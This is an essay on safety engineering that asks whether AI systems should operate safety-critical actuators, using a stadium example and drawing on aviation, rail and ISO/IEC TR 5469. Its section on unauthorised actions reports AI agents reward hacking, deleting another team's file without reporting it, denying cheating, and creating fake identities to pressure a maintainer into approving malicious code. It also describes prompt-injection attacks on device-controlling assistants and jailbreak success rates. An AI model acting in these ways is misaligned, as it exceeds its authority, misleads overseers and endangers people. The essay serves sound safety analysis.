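Aircraft designers begin with the effect of a failure on the aircraft, its crew and its passengers. The class of that effect determines how rare the failure must be and how rigorously engineers must develop any software that could cause it. The software levels come from DO-178C, the standard that aviation regulators accept for airborne software. These are the usual values for large passenger aircraft:

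| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a few passengers may die or suffer serious injury | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work | 10⁻³ | D |
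| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit | E |

The software level determines how much evidence the developer must produce; it is not a failure rate. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also exercise every outcome of each decision. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself.

These tests reveal little about a neural network, because its code performs mostly the same multiplications and additions whatever the input. A test with one picture of an empty runway might run every line of the code without showing how the network would respond to a runway with an aircraft on it. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that ISO/IEC TR 5469 reaches the same conclusion about code-coverage measures. The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* also finds existing certification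 rules for small aircraft inadequate for machine learning.

#### EASA's rules for AI

EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, is still writing its rules for AI. EASA (2026) divides AI systems into four levels by their relationship to the people using them. Level 0 automates information without any link to a decision, Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 acts under human oversight, and Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time. The levels don't measure potential harm. A Level 1 assistant that recommends the wrong runway could contribute to a catastrophe, which a Level 3 system that manages the cabin lights probably could not.

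EASA's first proposal, published in November 2025, contains general requirements for AI that assists or cooperates with people. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by 10 September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules a decision on these requirements for 2027. A second proposal, also with a 2027 target, will adapt them to particular areas of aviation, and rules for some further areas are due in 2028.

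In June 2026, EASA also released draft guidance on Level 3 systems, including operations with no human user present. It is technical guidance for later rules, so it does not authorise anyone to fly such a system.

EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough without training, suitable alerts and a workable way for that person to override the system and recover. It takes a similar approach to AI tools that approved organisations use on the ground. A tool needs formal qualification if people rely on its output in safety-related work without full, independent verification, but may not need it if somebody does that check.

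### The Boeing 737 MAX as a classification failure

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved conventional software with too little protection for the harm it could do. The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* links MCAS to the 737 MAX's larger engines, which made the aircraft aerodynamically unstable in critical situations.

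A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019. Flight Safety Foundation reports that everyone aboard both aircraft died. In each case, a false sensor reading repeatedly activated MCAS.

Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would respond immediately and correctly to an unwanted MCAS command. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that the pilots in both accidents had not responded as Boeing assumed. It also criticised US certification guidance for allowing such assumptions without clear direction on how several simultaneous alerts might affect a crew.

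The assumption matters because it can change the class of the failure. If pilots always stop the movement in time, an unwanted command mainly adds to their workload, which fits "major". If they fail to stop it, the aircraft crashes. Suppose an unwanted command occurs at the highest rate allowed for a major failure, 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and crews fail to correct it 1 time in 10, the rate Britain's HSE assumes for operators responding to an alarm. The aircraft would then crash 10⁻⁶ times per flight hour, a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic failure. Cockpits differ from control rooms, but even if crews failed only 1 time in 1,000, the crash rate would be ten times the limit.

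The pilots were also a poor independent protection, because the false reading that activated MCAS set off other cockpit warnings that made the emergency harder to diagnose. Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to all the possible alerts together, according to Aerospace America. Boeing also rejected the idea of an indicator light for MCAS, according to the House committee's report.

MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. It could have been designed to compare them and switch off when they disagreed. Losing MCAS for the rest of a flight would have been much safer than having it repeatedly push the nose down, so the assessors should have given more weight to spurious action than to failure on demand.

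Boeing also increased MCAS's authority during development, allowing it to move the horizontal tail further and operate at lower speeds than in the original design. Boeing did not adequately reassess the hazard. The function's name and purpose stayed much the same, but it could now do more harm. A stadium could easily make the same mistake if a software update let the command that opens one exit gate open all of them. Owners should reclassify a control whenever its command can do more than before.

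### When a human reaction counts as protection

All four fields restrain complicated equipment with something simpler or with a second source of information. They differ in how much credit they give people for catching failures that these safeguards miss.

| Field | What determines the grade | What limits an automation error | Credit for human reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | Tolerable hazard rate | Train protection applies the brakes | None needed against speeding; at GoA 1 and 2, people still watch for obstacles |
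| Road signals | No scale of grades; protection against conflicting greens is a fixed requirement | Conflict monitor starts flashing signals | Nobody has to detect the fault, but drivers must obey the flashing signals |
| Cars | Severity, exposure and controllability | Simple limits, such as one on steering force | Lowers the ASIL while the driver is watching; very little at Level 3 and above |
| Aviation | Effect on the aircraft and the people aboard | Redundant equipment and limits on authority | Can lower the failure class if the manufacturer justifies the assumed response |

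Much of the difference comes from what a machine can safely do by itself. A train protection system can brake without human approval because a stationary train is usually safe. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state, so its designers rely more on equipment that keeps working and on pilots who can fly without the failed part.

The amount of credit also depends on what the person has to do. A C1 rating in a car means that at least 99% of drivers are expected to cope, while HSE assumes only 90% for an operator answering an alarm. Both figures may be reasonable, because a driver with hands on the wheel feels the car drift and already knows how to correct it. An operator has to notice an alarm, work out its cause and choose a response. The 737 MAX pilots also had their hands on the controls, but their problem was more like the operator's.

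At the stadium, a steward standing beside an open gate is more like the driver, and the control-room operator is more like the 737 MAX pilots. If the operator is supposed to hold the crowd back from a full platform during a fire, the owners should test whether the operator can do it with the fire alarm sounding, the radio busy and several phones ringing. Until the operator has passed that test, the exit gates need a protection that doesn't depend on the control room.

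## Why AI systems are kept off live safety-critical actuators, and the case against

A control-room operator may react too slowly to hold back a crowd. An AI system could watch every camera at once and send a command within seconds, so the stadium's owners might reasonably want it to operate the exit gates. The usual advice is that it shouldn't, at least not directly. The argument for that advice has five premises:

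1. A wrong command to a safety-critical control can injure somebody before anything else steps in.
2. Anyone who gives an AI system such a control should therefore be able to show beforehand how rarely it fails.
3. For a system that learned its behaviour from data, nobody can usually show this to the standard these controls need.
4. AI agents sometimes take actions nobody authorised, and outsiders can sometimes manipulate them.
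5. Keeping the AI system off the control does less harm than its mistakes would.

By definition, a wrong command to a safety-critical control can injure people, and hardly anyone objects to asking for evidence before an AI system operates one. The main disagreements are about whether that evidence exists and what people lose while they wait for it.

### Proving reliability by testing

Suppose the AI system's job is to open the exit gates in a fire, and the owners want to show by testing that it fails less than 1 time in 100. If its true probability of failure on demand (PFD) is p, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that is no better than the limit will sometimes get through by luck. For 95% confidence, the owners need enough trials that such a system would pass only 5% of the time:

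(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.01, the answer is 298.1, which rounds up to 299. Even at five real demands a year, which is a lot for a stadium, 299 demands would take about 60 years.

| PFD to demonstrate | SIL that begins there | Failure-free trials | Years at five real demands a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | SIL 1 | 29 | 6 |
| 0.01 | SIL 2 | 299 | 60 |
| 0.001 | SIL 3 | 2,995 | 599 |
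| 0.0001 | SIL 4 | 29,956 | 5,991 |

These numbers apply only if the system never fails during testing. A test plan that allows for one failure needs 473 trials to support a PFD of 0.01, which would take about 95 years. Even then, the owners must leave the system unchanged after the failure. If they fix it, they have a different system and must restart the trials.

The formula assumes the trials are independent, which looks like a weak point. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that, for failure-free testing, a deliberately conservative treatment of doubt about independence gives almost the same confidence as assuming it. A bigger worry is that the trials may not resemble a real fire. The owners could run 299 drills with volunteers on dry mornings and still know little about a frightened crowd in the rain.

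#### Nobody tests the operator this way

The duty operator has not been tested on 299 fires either, which might make the arithmetic seem unfair to AI, but safety engineers don't assume the operator is very reliable. HSE assumes that a person answering an alarm fails 1 time in 10, and an AI system would need only 29 successes to show that it could match that rate. Most safety-critical functions need a lower failure rate. Equipment such as the boiler trip achieves one mainly because engineers can inspect its design.

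Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe how assurance works for aircraft. Engineers identify the hazards, specify how the system must behave, and then verify that the implementation meets the specification. The verification methods are fairly elementary (code reviews, automated code analysis and testing), yet Bloomfield and Rushby attribute no modern aircraft accident to a failure of verification. They trace the 737 MAX crashes to the earlier work on hazards. Verification relies on understanding how the implementation works in every circumstance, which they think is seldom feasible for learned behaviour.

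Understanding the design can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose engineers are already 90% confident that the PFD is no worse than 0.001. To be cautious, they assume it is exactly 0.001 if they are right and just above 0.01 if they are wrong. Each success then multiplies the odds that they are right by 0.999/0.99. The odds start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, which takes 83 successes instead of 299. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) applies similar reasoning to driverless cars and finds that high prior confidence could reduce the failure-free miles required to a feasible number.

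The 90% figure still needs evidence to support it. Engineers can derive it for a relay circuit from the wiring diagram and decades of failure records, but for a neural network the figure itself is in dispute.

#### Simulators, shared records and updates

A simulator can run 3,000 evacuations overnight, which would be enough to show a PFD of 0.001 if simulated evacuations counted as much as real ones. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* says complete testing may be feasible where engineers have high confidence that a simulation is realistic. But if they are only 90% sure that the simulator reproduces what matters, such as smoke on a camera lens or people turning back for their children, even a million successful runs cannot by themselves make them 95% sure that the gates meet that PFD.

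Simulation is much better at finding faults than at ruling them out, because one realistic failure is enough to reject a design. CISA and its partners recommend starting with simple test set-ups and moving to real hardware before any trial in production. They add that virtual controllers can speed up the process when physical effects do not need modelling. An exit gate does need that modelling, because its physical effects on the crowd are most of the problem.

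A supplier could also pool real experience. If 60 stadiums ran the same system and each had five real demands a year, they would collect 300 trials a year. This is probably the best answer to the arithmetic. The AI system wouldn't have to be connected to the gates, since engineers could record what it would have commanded and compare that with what was needed. But they couldn't see how the crowd would have reacted to its commands.

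Pooling works only if the sites are alike in the ways that matter. Khlaaf wants every AI system to have an operational design domain, a written description of the conditions in which it should work. An AI system that has worked well in grounds with wide ramps may be outside its domain in one with steep stairs. General-purpose models have no such domain, and Khlaaf argues that this makes their risks intractable to evaluate.

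Model updates also weaken the evidence from trials. An engineer who changes one line of an ordinary gate program can usually trace which functions it affects. Retraining a neural network can change its response to almost any input, so trials of the old version establish little about the new one. If the supplier replaces the model once a year, a single stadium gets five trials of each version. Five successes rule out only a PFD above about 0.45, which is nearly useless as evidence of safety.

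The owners could sensibly refuse updates and keep a version they have tested, but the building will still change. CISA and its partners warn of drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as it receives data unlike its training data. A new stand or a different camera could cause drift even if nobody changes the model.

### Unauthorised actions by AI agents

Failure rates mostly measure honest mistakes, but AI agents also sometimes break a task's rules to complete it. Researchers call this reward hacking when the agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring but defeats the purpose. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2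 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it.

A cheating rate of 0.8% is not equivalent to a PFD of 0.008, which would fall in the SIL 2 band. The test counts cheating but not honest errors, so a model that never cheated could still open the wrong gate. The scenarios also aren't fires, and the estimates are loose. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, whose measured rate is 4.1%. The results do show that the choice of model matters a great deal, since an owner who buys "an AI agent" without asking which one could misjudge its cheating rate by a factor of nearly 80.

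Agents may also give a false account of what they did. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

The same institute reported a more serious case in August. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes 122 test runs with seven models, in which the institute found 19 actions across 10 runs that went beyond what the test allowed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. In one run it created fake identities and pressed a real software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

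The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, and some of the instructions were misconfigured. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker that if you ask an AI system to hack, it hacks, and that talk of "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. Her objection to the term is fair, but some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task properly, and the people running a stadium would also make configuration mistakes.

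There is plenty of evidence from outside the laboratory, but its quality is poor. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts, mostly from 2025 and 2026. About 17.2% involved destructive actions, 6.6% involved unauthorised access, and 3.4% caused severe or irreversible harm. Nobody verified the reports, a language model classified them, and people rarely post about an agent that behaved well, so the collection cannot show how often such incidents happen. Still, the reports make it hard to believe that the laboratory results come only from artificial tests.

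#### Does this apply to a building?

Most of this evidence comes from software tasks in which an agent has many tools and many ways to cheat. An agent that can only change the lounge temperature has far fewer. The percentages therefore don't transfer, although the type of failure might. For example, an agent told to clear the crowd-density alarms before kick-off could raise the alarm threshold instead of reducing the crowding.

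The closest evidence comes from *Narrow and Deep* (2026), in which language-model agents adjusted a real air-conditioning plant and a safety layer checked every command before it reached the plant. Over 14 runs, the layer refused 25 of 61 commands. Fifteen would have changed a setting that was off limits for that run, nine exceeded the total change allowed, and one was too large a step. One run ended early because the agent kept requesting changes after it had used up the total change allowed. The agents still brought the temperature or humidity into the target range in 12 of the 14 runs.

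The 41% refusal rate is less alarming than it sounds, because 11 of the 25 refused commands concerned the chilled-water setting, which the plant's own documentation advises adjusting together with the supply-air setting. The agents were following decent engineering advice, as a new human engineer might have, but their permissions for that run did not cover it. On an exit gate, however, a command outside the permitted range can injure people whether it is well-meant or malicious.

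*Narrow and Deep* also reports that the agents' accounts did not always match what they had done. Together with the results on cheating, this suggests that the stadium should take its record of each command from the gate controller and never from the agent.

No comparable evidence exists for controls that can kill people, so neither side can cite a track record. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of research on heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), found no paper in which a language model issued commands that directly affect safety, such as emergency ventilation, without human oversight. The review attributes this absence to restraint among researchers.

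Language models can do some kinds of control work. *From Detection to Action* (2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which a group of language-model agents adjusted actuator settings in real time to regulate an industrial temperature, and another in which a language model acted as an HVAC controller. But according to *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), studies in this field typically cover a single task on a single plant and seldom check the model's proposals against how the plant would respond.

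### Hostile instructions

Unlike a smoke detector, which only senses smoke, an AI assistant may read emails, calendar entries, web pages and signs in front of a camera, any of which could contain text written to change what it does. Security researchers showed in 2025 that hostile text could make an AI assistant operate devices in a home, including lights and shutters. CISA and its partners list this kind of attack among the risks specific to AI.

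Resistance to manipulation varies widely between models and has improved, but an attacker who can try many times is still likely to succeed. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, people who tried to make models misbehave succeeded in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts. Against the most resistant model, they succeeded in 0.3% of attempts. If each try is independent, an attacker with a 0.3% success rate needs about 1,000 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success. A stadium assistant that answers questions from 40,000 ticket holders could receive that many messages before half-time. The contest didn't involve gates or sirens, so the rate for a stadium could be higher or lower.

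In Booz Allen's October 2026 test, AI models met every objective in eight scenarios on an isolated industrial network, as Townsend reports.

An AI system that reads outside text and can also command the gates gives anyone who can send it text a possible route to the gates. Removing either ability closes that route. Ordinary controllers are open to attack too, and supporters of AI could fairly say that owners should secure the network whatever is connected to it, but attacking an ordinary controller usually requires access to it.

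### The joint guidance

CISA and its partners published the best-known version of the rule in December 2025. Their guidance says that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The stated reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can invent plausible but false information.

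In their guidance, the agencies tell owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is involved. They don't forbid it, though people often cite the guidance as a ban on AI in safety systems. Their list of AI uses includes the small models inside local controllers. They also want a way to return to conventional automation or manual control whenever an AI system's output falls below set thresholds. Their strong wording is about language models and similar systems making safety decisions.

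The guidance contains no failure rates and predates the models that Gray Swan tested in late 2026. A supporter of AI could argue that it is out of date, and some of the newer models do cheat less. But a better model doesn't by itself fix two other problems the agencies point out: current technical standards for AI mostly address office IT, and AI systems may not meet the safety standards for operational technology.

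### Learned systems that already control equipment

Driverless cars are the strongest counterexample. They rely heavily on learned models and steer and brake with nobody at the wheel, so they operate live safety-critical actuators. Waymo's researchers compared the company's first 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same places. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for the company and there were few serious crashes, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a difference that large is unlikely to be an artifact of the method.

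This refutes any claim that a learned system can never be safe enough for such a control. It also shows how hard the evidence is to gather. A fleet collects more experience in a day than a stadium's exit gates would in a century, because cars meet other traffic constantly and stadium fires are rare. Waymo also spent years testing with people at the wheel who could take over. Even then, rare outcomes take longer to measure. US traffic kills roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so by the same formula a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower.

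A system with a good average record can also respond badly to an unusual event. In October 2023 another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, which is normally the safe thing to do, and dragged her about 20 feet. Evacuations are also unusual, so a system's average on quiet match days would be a poor guide to how it would handle one.

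Two industrial cases had large reported energy savings but are less relevant to the rule. For 35 days in early 2022, a Yokogawa AI system that had learned by trial and error controlled valves on a distillation column at a chemical plant in Japan. Staff had previously set the valves by hand because conventional automatic control was inadequate. ENEOS Materials, which runs the plant, adopted the system permanently in 2023, and the companies reported about 40% less steam use. In 2018, Google gave an AI system direct control of cooling in some of its data centres, after two years in which the system had only made recommendations. It chose new settings every five minutes, within limits that the operators had fixed, and Google reported average energy savings of about 30%.

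Both systems controlled live actuators without waiting for approval, so a blanket ban on AI control of live actuators would have wasted a lot of energy. But overheated servers shut down without hurting anyone. A distillation column is more dangerous, so it normally has separate relief valves and trips. With protections like these in place, both controls belong in the operational tier.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, gives a mathematical reason why settings like these are easier to hand over to a model. Suppose the model chooses a setting that is wrong by δ. If the controller's command never changes by more than L times the change in the setting, the command is wrong by at most Lδ. A stable controller can absorb a disturbance of limited size. The lounge thermostat behaves like this, because a setpoint one degree too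 high makes the room slightly warm.

Unlike a thermostat, a gate lock is either open or shut, so no error is small. Timeouts are also worse for the gate. In Du and Chan's scheme, the controller keeps the last setting when the model fails to answer, which is harmless for a thermostat but may leave the gate locked. Even for the thermostat, the argument holds only if there is a known limit on how often δ gets large. Du and Chan call their result a design template rather than a theorem, and they name the widespread lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

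### Fixed rules, and their false alarms

For decades, boiler trips, train protection systems and conflict monitors at road junctions have operated safety-critical actuators without human approval. They follow fixed rules that an engineer can read, so the objection that nobody can verify learned behaviour does not apply to them. The joint guidance makes roughly the same distinction. It concentrates on machine learning, language models and agents, and describes some safety instrumented systems as automation without machine learning.

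Letting fixed-rule automation act on weak evidence is often justified. On Japan's bullet-train lines, seismometers detect the first, weaker waves of an earthquake, and the system cuts the power so that trains begin braking before the strong shaking arrives. In the magnitude 9 earthquake of March 2011, no bullet train carrying passengers derailed. This approach also produces occasional false alarms. In August 2016, Japan's weather agency mistakenly warned of a magnitude 9 earthquake near Tokyo, and some railways briefly stopped their trains.

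That trade-off is worthwhile because the two errors differ so much in harm. If F is the harm from acting needlessly and M is the harm from failing to act when needed, acting does less harm on average whenever the probability of real danger is above F / (F + M). Suppose a needless train stop does 1 unit of harm and a failure to stop before an earthquake does 1,000. The train should stop if the danger is even 0.1% likely. For the exit gates, suppose that opening them needlessly onto a full platform is a third as harmful as leaving them shut in a fire. The threshold rises to 25%, and a system that opened them when the probability of fire was only 0.1% would do far more harm than good.

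The threshold depends on the harm rather than the technology, so it also supports some uses of AI. A learned system that is often wrong may still be worth having if its false alarms do little harm and its correct ones save lives.

### The harm of not acting

The weakest premise in the argument for the rule is that keeping AI off a control does less harm than the AI's mistakes would. An unused control can also leave people in danger, as when nobody sounded Maui's warning sirens during the 2023 wildfires. If an AI system would have opened a gate that a distracted operator left shut, the people who barred it from operating the gate bear some responsibility for the result. They are rarely blamed, which probably makes institutions too cautious.

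How much this matters depends on what would act in the AI system's place. At the exit gates, a fire panel already releases the latches by a fixed rule. Suppose the panel fails in 1 fire out of 20 and the stadium has one serious fire every ten years. An AI system that detected every fire, connected as a second trigger, would help once in 200 years. At the same ratio of harms as before, one needless release onto a full platform every 67 years would cancel that benefit. It would be easier to repair the panel than to show that any current AI system makes needless releases less often than that, which would be hard.

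The case for using a learned model is stronger where no simple sensor can detect the danger. Smoke and pressure have thresholds, but the danger in a crowd also depends on how it moves, so a crowd can be deadly at a lower density than a safe one elsewhere. A learned model may be the only automatic way to detect a crush before people start to fall, and the stewards may not see it in time. Refusing to use the model there would be hard to defend, but it could be used without controlling the gates. It could alert the stewards or send the signaller a request to slow approaching trains. A false warning wastes only a few minutes, provided it doesn't happen so often that people stop responding.

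### The version of the rule that survives

"Keep AI away from safety-critical equipment" is too broad. It conflicts with the record of driverless cars, and people who read "AI" loosely could use it against fixed-rule safety systems that save lives. A narrower rule fits the evidence better:

*A learned system should not have the final say over a live safety-critical actuator unless its operator has shown, for that version of the system and those operating conditions, that the complete function is as reliable as the hazard requires.*

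"The complete function" matters because the evidence need not all come from the model. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend pairing a component that engineers can't verify with a guard that they can, and a good enough guard can supply most of the evidence. The words "that version" make a model update a reason to review the evidence. The rule covers refusals as well as commands, because an AI system that can stop the fire panel from opening the gates has final control over them just as much as one that opens them.

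Driverless cars with a long enough record can meet this standard, at least for common kinds of crash. Data-centre cooling doesn't need to meet it. Language-model agents do not currently meet it for sirens, gates or evacuation messages. The case for the rule is strong for these agents because the doubts about proof, unauthorised actions and hostile text all apply at once. Adding a human approver doesn't fully answer those doubts, since approvers make errors too.

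One fair objection is that the rule could perpetuate itself, because AI systems that are never given control can't build the track record they need to be given it. Du and Chan say that their own preference for keeping language models in a supervisory role reflects what engineers can currently prove, not a fundamental limitation. The stadium could build that record without the risk by letting an AI system watch every match and log when it would have opened the gates or held the crowd, without connecting it to the latches. After a few seasons at enough grounds, the owners would have actual data for the formula.

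## Deciding what the AI system may do in each tier

Several seasons of logging what an AI system would have done may eventually justify giving it more control. Until then, the stadium's owners need a rule for what it may do, and a control's tier is a sensible starting point.

### Four permissions

The owners can choose from four permissions for each control:

- Read: the AI system receives a copy of the control's data, and staff use its output for later work such as planning maintenance.
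- Advise: it also gives staff forecasts or recommendations while they are running the site, and a person decides whether to send a command.
- Act within fixed limits: it sends commands without waiting for approval, and equipment outside the AI system rejects any command beyond the limits.
- No command path: none of its logins, network connections or shared programs can carry a command to the control, though it may still read or advise.

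"No command path" is stricter than "advise". An AI system that has a login to the gate controller has a command path until somebody removes the login, even if the system is instructed only to make recommendations.

| Tier | Default | When it may do more | When it should do less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | Act within fixed limits | Seldom necessary | The control shares a command path with a more dangerous function |
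| Operational | Advise | Act within fixed limits, once the site meets the five conditions below | Staff have started to follow the advice without reading it |
| Safety-critical | No command path; may read, and may advise on agreed subjects | Only with evidence that the complete function is reliable enough | Wrong advice could delay a protective action |

Advice is the default for operational controls even though another protection should prevent an injury. An AI system that makes more mistakes than the old controller would call on that protection more often, and the protection may itself fail. A trial period as an adviser lets the owners find out how often the system is wrong while a person can still reject its mistakes. After that, it may act if the site meets these conditions:

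1. The protection that put the control in the operational tier has passed a test, and the AI system cannot change it or switch it off.
2. Fixed limits cover the permitted range, the size of each change and the total change in a day.
3. The ordinary controller takes over if the AI system stops responding, and anyone on duty can switch to it.
4. Staff have compared the system's advice with their own decisions on match days and quiet days, in hot and cold weather.
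5. Safety systems will not have to step in more often than their designers assumed.

The lounge thermostat could probably meet all five within a year. Phone messages to ticket holders probably could not, because the safeguard against a wrong message is a line of stewards, and nobody can realistically test whether they would turn back thousands of people sent to a closed station. An AI system could still draft the messages for the duty manager to send.

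An exception for a safety-critical control needs evidence about the complete function and should cover only one command. For example, permission to start smoke-extraction fans should not include permission to stop them during a fire. The exception should end whenever the supplier changes the model.

### Permissions for four of the stadium's controls

The limits in this table are examples, and a real site would set its own.

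| Control | Tier | What the AI system may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-stall queue times | Informational | Publish waiting times in an approved format | Write free text, or leave a time on screen after five minutes without new data |
| Lounge temperature | Operational | Recommend setpoints; after a successful trial, set them between 19 and 24°C | Change the setpoint by more than 1°C in half an hour, or alter the thermal cut-out |
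| Exit-gate release | Safety-critical | Read gate and crowd data; warn staff and the railway's signaller about crowding | Open or shut the gates, or recommend keeping them shut during a fire alarm |
| Spoken evacuation message | Safety-critical | Help write and translate scripts before the season starts | Choose, change or play a message during an emergency |

The AI system may continue to display queue times only if the owners have fitted the relay that disconnects the screens from the scheduling software during a fire alarm.

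For the exit gates, wrong advice can be as harmful as a wrong command. An operator who reads "platform full, hold the gates" during a fire may hesitate, and even a short delay could start a crush. A crowding warning is useful in normal operation, so the owners could let the AI system give it but hide it from the gate operator's screen once the fire alarm sounds. The signaller should keep receiving it, because slowing an approaching train is useful even during a fire.

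The evacuation message is unusual because the AI system can help most before the emergency. A speaker of each language can check the translation in advance, and the fire panel can then play recordings that no AI system can change.

### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 grades AI near a safety function

The four permissions suit a site's owners. Engineers who build safety systems can use a finer scale from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The report offers guidance rather than requirements, and it presents the scale as an example. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the report is needed because mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid using AI.

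The scale's usage levels describe how much influence the AI has on a safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible stadium example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make its decisions automatically | A camera model that releases the exit gates when it detects a fire |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make its decisions | A model inside the gate-release system that diagnoses worn latches |
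| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | A tool that writes the program for releasing the gates |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot make automatic decisions | A tool that helps write a program for reporting latch faults to staff |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Advice on boiler settings that changes how often the pressure trip has to act |
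| D | Outside the safety function, and kept separate so that it has no effect on it | A queue-time model on its own network |

Level B is easy to overlook because the AI is no longer in use once the equipment is running. But if an AI tool makes a mistake in the gate program, the mistake will still be there during a fire, even if no AI system is connected to the gates.

The second scale rates how well engineers can check the technology. Class I technology can meet existing functional-safety standards. Examples include a simple formula in which an engineer chose every number, or a formula that a computer learned from data and an engineer checked. Class II technology cannot fully meet those standards, but additional methods can cover the unmet requirements. Class III technology cannot meet the standards either, and no known additional methods can cover the unmet requirements.

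Parts of the same product can belong to different classes. In a neural network, the software libraries that do the arithmetic may be class I because engineers can review them like any other code, while the trained model is more likely to be class II or III. A large language model would presumably be class III in most safety work.

Combining the two scales gives this table:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
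|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Existing functional-safety methods | Existing methods, plus further requirements that depend on the usage level | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
| D | Existing functional-safety methods | Existing functional-safety methods | Existing functional-safety methods |

The important boundary is between levels C and D. A developer has no accepted way to use a class III model at level C, but can use one at level D with ordinary methods. At level D the model may also continue to learn in service, while up to level C it may learn only during development. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to describe their systems as level D.

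ISO and IEC are still preparing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Serbia's standards institute lists its third part, which contains examples of application, as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. In October 2026, researchers still described the specification as under development. A supplier cannot yet truthfully claim to comply with a published version, and anyone designing to the draft should expect changes.

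### Why advice can be level C

At levels C and D, the AI is outside the safety function. The technical report's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate, which is how often the safety system has to act. An AI that only gives advice can change the demand rate without any connection to the safety system, because people may run the equipment differently in response.

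In the earlier example of the stadium's boiler, the pressure rose dangerously 0.1 times a year, and the trip had to act in a tenth of those cases. A PFD of 0.005 was just low enough to meet the limit of 0.00001 fatal accidents a year.

Suppose an AI system recommends running the boiler at a higher pressure before kick-off, and the engineers agree. The boiler then runs closer to its pressure limit, and dangerous rises in pressure become five times as common. Better advice might instead make them half as common as they were before.

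| | No AI advice | Advice that reduces the margin | Advice that increases the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pressure rises per year | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Demands on the trip per year | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Fatal accidents per year | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.000005 |

The trip is equally reliable in all three columns, and the AI system cannot send it a command. But the advice is not level D, because it can make a fatal accident five times as likely. A model that estimates next month's gas bill from a copy of the meter readings could be level D, as long as nobody runs the boiler differently because of its estimate.

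Helpful advice is also level C. The technical report assigns AI to this level if it clearly reduces risk and its failure would not be critical to keeping the risk acceptable. The AI could stop qualifying if the owners came to rely on that reduction. If they bought a cheaper trip with a PFD of 0.01 because the AI had halved the demands, the boiler would meet its limit only while the advice kept demands that low. The AI's failure would then be critical, so level C would no longer apply.

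### A hydrogen forecast that claims level D

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, October 2026) presents an AI system that tests this boundary. The system forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship takes on compressed fuel.

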